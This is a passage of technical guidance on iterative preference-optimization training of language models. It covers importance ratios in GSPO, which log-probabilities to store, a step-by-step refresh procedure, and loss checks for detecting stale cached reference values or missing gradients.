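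The ratio is always 1 if the trainer uses each batch for a single update and the sampler has the latest weights, because the current and old probabilities are then the same. A program can therefore use a copy of the current probability, without its gradient, as the old one. This shortcut is wrong if the trainer uses a batch more than once, the sampler has outdated weights, or a replay buffer supplies answers from earlier steps.

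Some systems recompute the old log-probabilities with the training software right after sampling, before the weights change. Both parts of the ratio then have the same numerical errors, which makes the clipping limits more reliable, but the ratio no longer corrects for the difference between the sampling and training software. This difference can matter a great deal for GSPO, which averages over the whole response. Hugging Face's settings for reproducing GSPO only allow ratios from 0.9997 to 1.0004. If the old log-probabilities came from the sampling software, a consistent discrepancy of 0.001 per token would exceed the upper limit before the policy had changed.

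Those settings also give the KL penalty a weight of zero, so GSPO needs the sampler's log-probabilities and no reference model, while standard DPO needs the reference model's log-probabilities and not the sampler's. Code that switches between the two methods should not store both sets of values in one column called "old log-probabilities".

### Carrying out the refresh

For each response, the developer should store:

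- the exact prompt and response tokens, including the template's markers and the end marker;
- the sampler's checkpoint, temperature, top-p, software version and numerical precision;
- the sampler's log-probability for each token, with a note on whether it includes the effects of temperature and truncation;
- the round and update at which the sampler wrote it.

Each pair also needs its label and the name and version of the judge. Every cached reference value needs the identity of the reference weights, the tokenizer and template versions, the maximum length and the precision. With this record, the developer can carry out the refresh in the following order:

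1. Save the current policy as a checkpoint and load it into the sampler.
2. Sample new responses and record the sampler's log-probabilities.
3. Before any update, evaluate these responses with the training software, using the same weights, tokens and sampling settings. Investigate any difference from the recorded values that is too large for rounding.
4. Have the judge label the new pairs.
5. Choose the reference model for the next round and discard every cached value that came from a different one.
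6. Compute the missing reference values for old and new pairs with the same code.
7. Start training, and recompute the policy's log-probabilities at every update. Leave the sampler's column alone.

The most useful check is to compute each pair's loss before the first update. If the policy and the reference model are identical, every pair, old or new, should have a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.693. If only the new pairs do, the log-probabilities stored for the old pairs are probably wrong. Averaging over pairs can hide the error, because margins of 0.1 and −0.1 give an average loss of 0.694. The 0.693 figure applies to the standard unweighted loss. The hinge loss in Hugging Face's sample code starts at 1, and WPO multiplies 0.693 by each pair's weight.

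Small deviations can be harmless, because the same checkpoint can give slightly different log-probabilities as policy and as reference if it is loaded at different precisions. TRL loads the policy in 32-bit precision when given only its name, but a reference model loaded separately uses the precision in its own configuration. Hugging Face also shows how to load the reference model in 8-bit to save memory. TRL averages the logged loss over 10 updates by default, so an evaluation before the first update gives a cleaner reading.

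If the developer keeps the original reference model, the worked pair's loss should start the second round at 0.474, so 0.693 is the wrong target. A better test in that case is to recompute the reference log-probabilities for about 100 old pairs and compare them with the cache.

Neither test detects a missing gradient, because stored policy log-probabilities can give the correct initial loss. To check for a missing gradient, the developer can train on a batch of only old pairs and confirm that the gradient is not zero and that the policy's log-probabilities change after the update. For reweighting methods, the new pairs' importance ratios should be close to 1 before the first update if the sampler used temperature 1 without truncation. The old pairs' ratios should vary.
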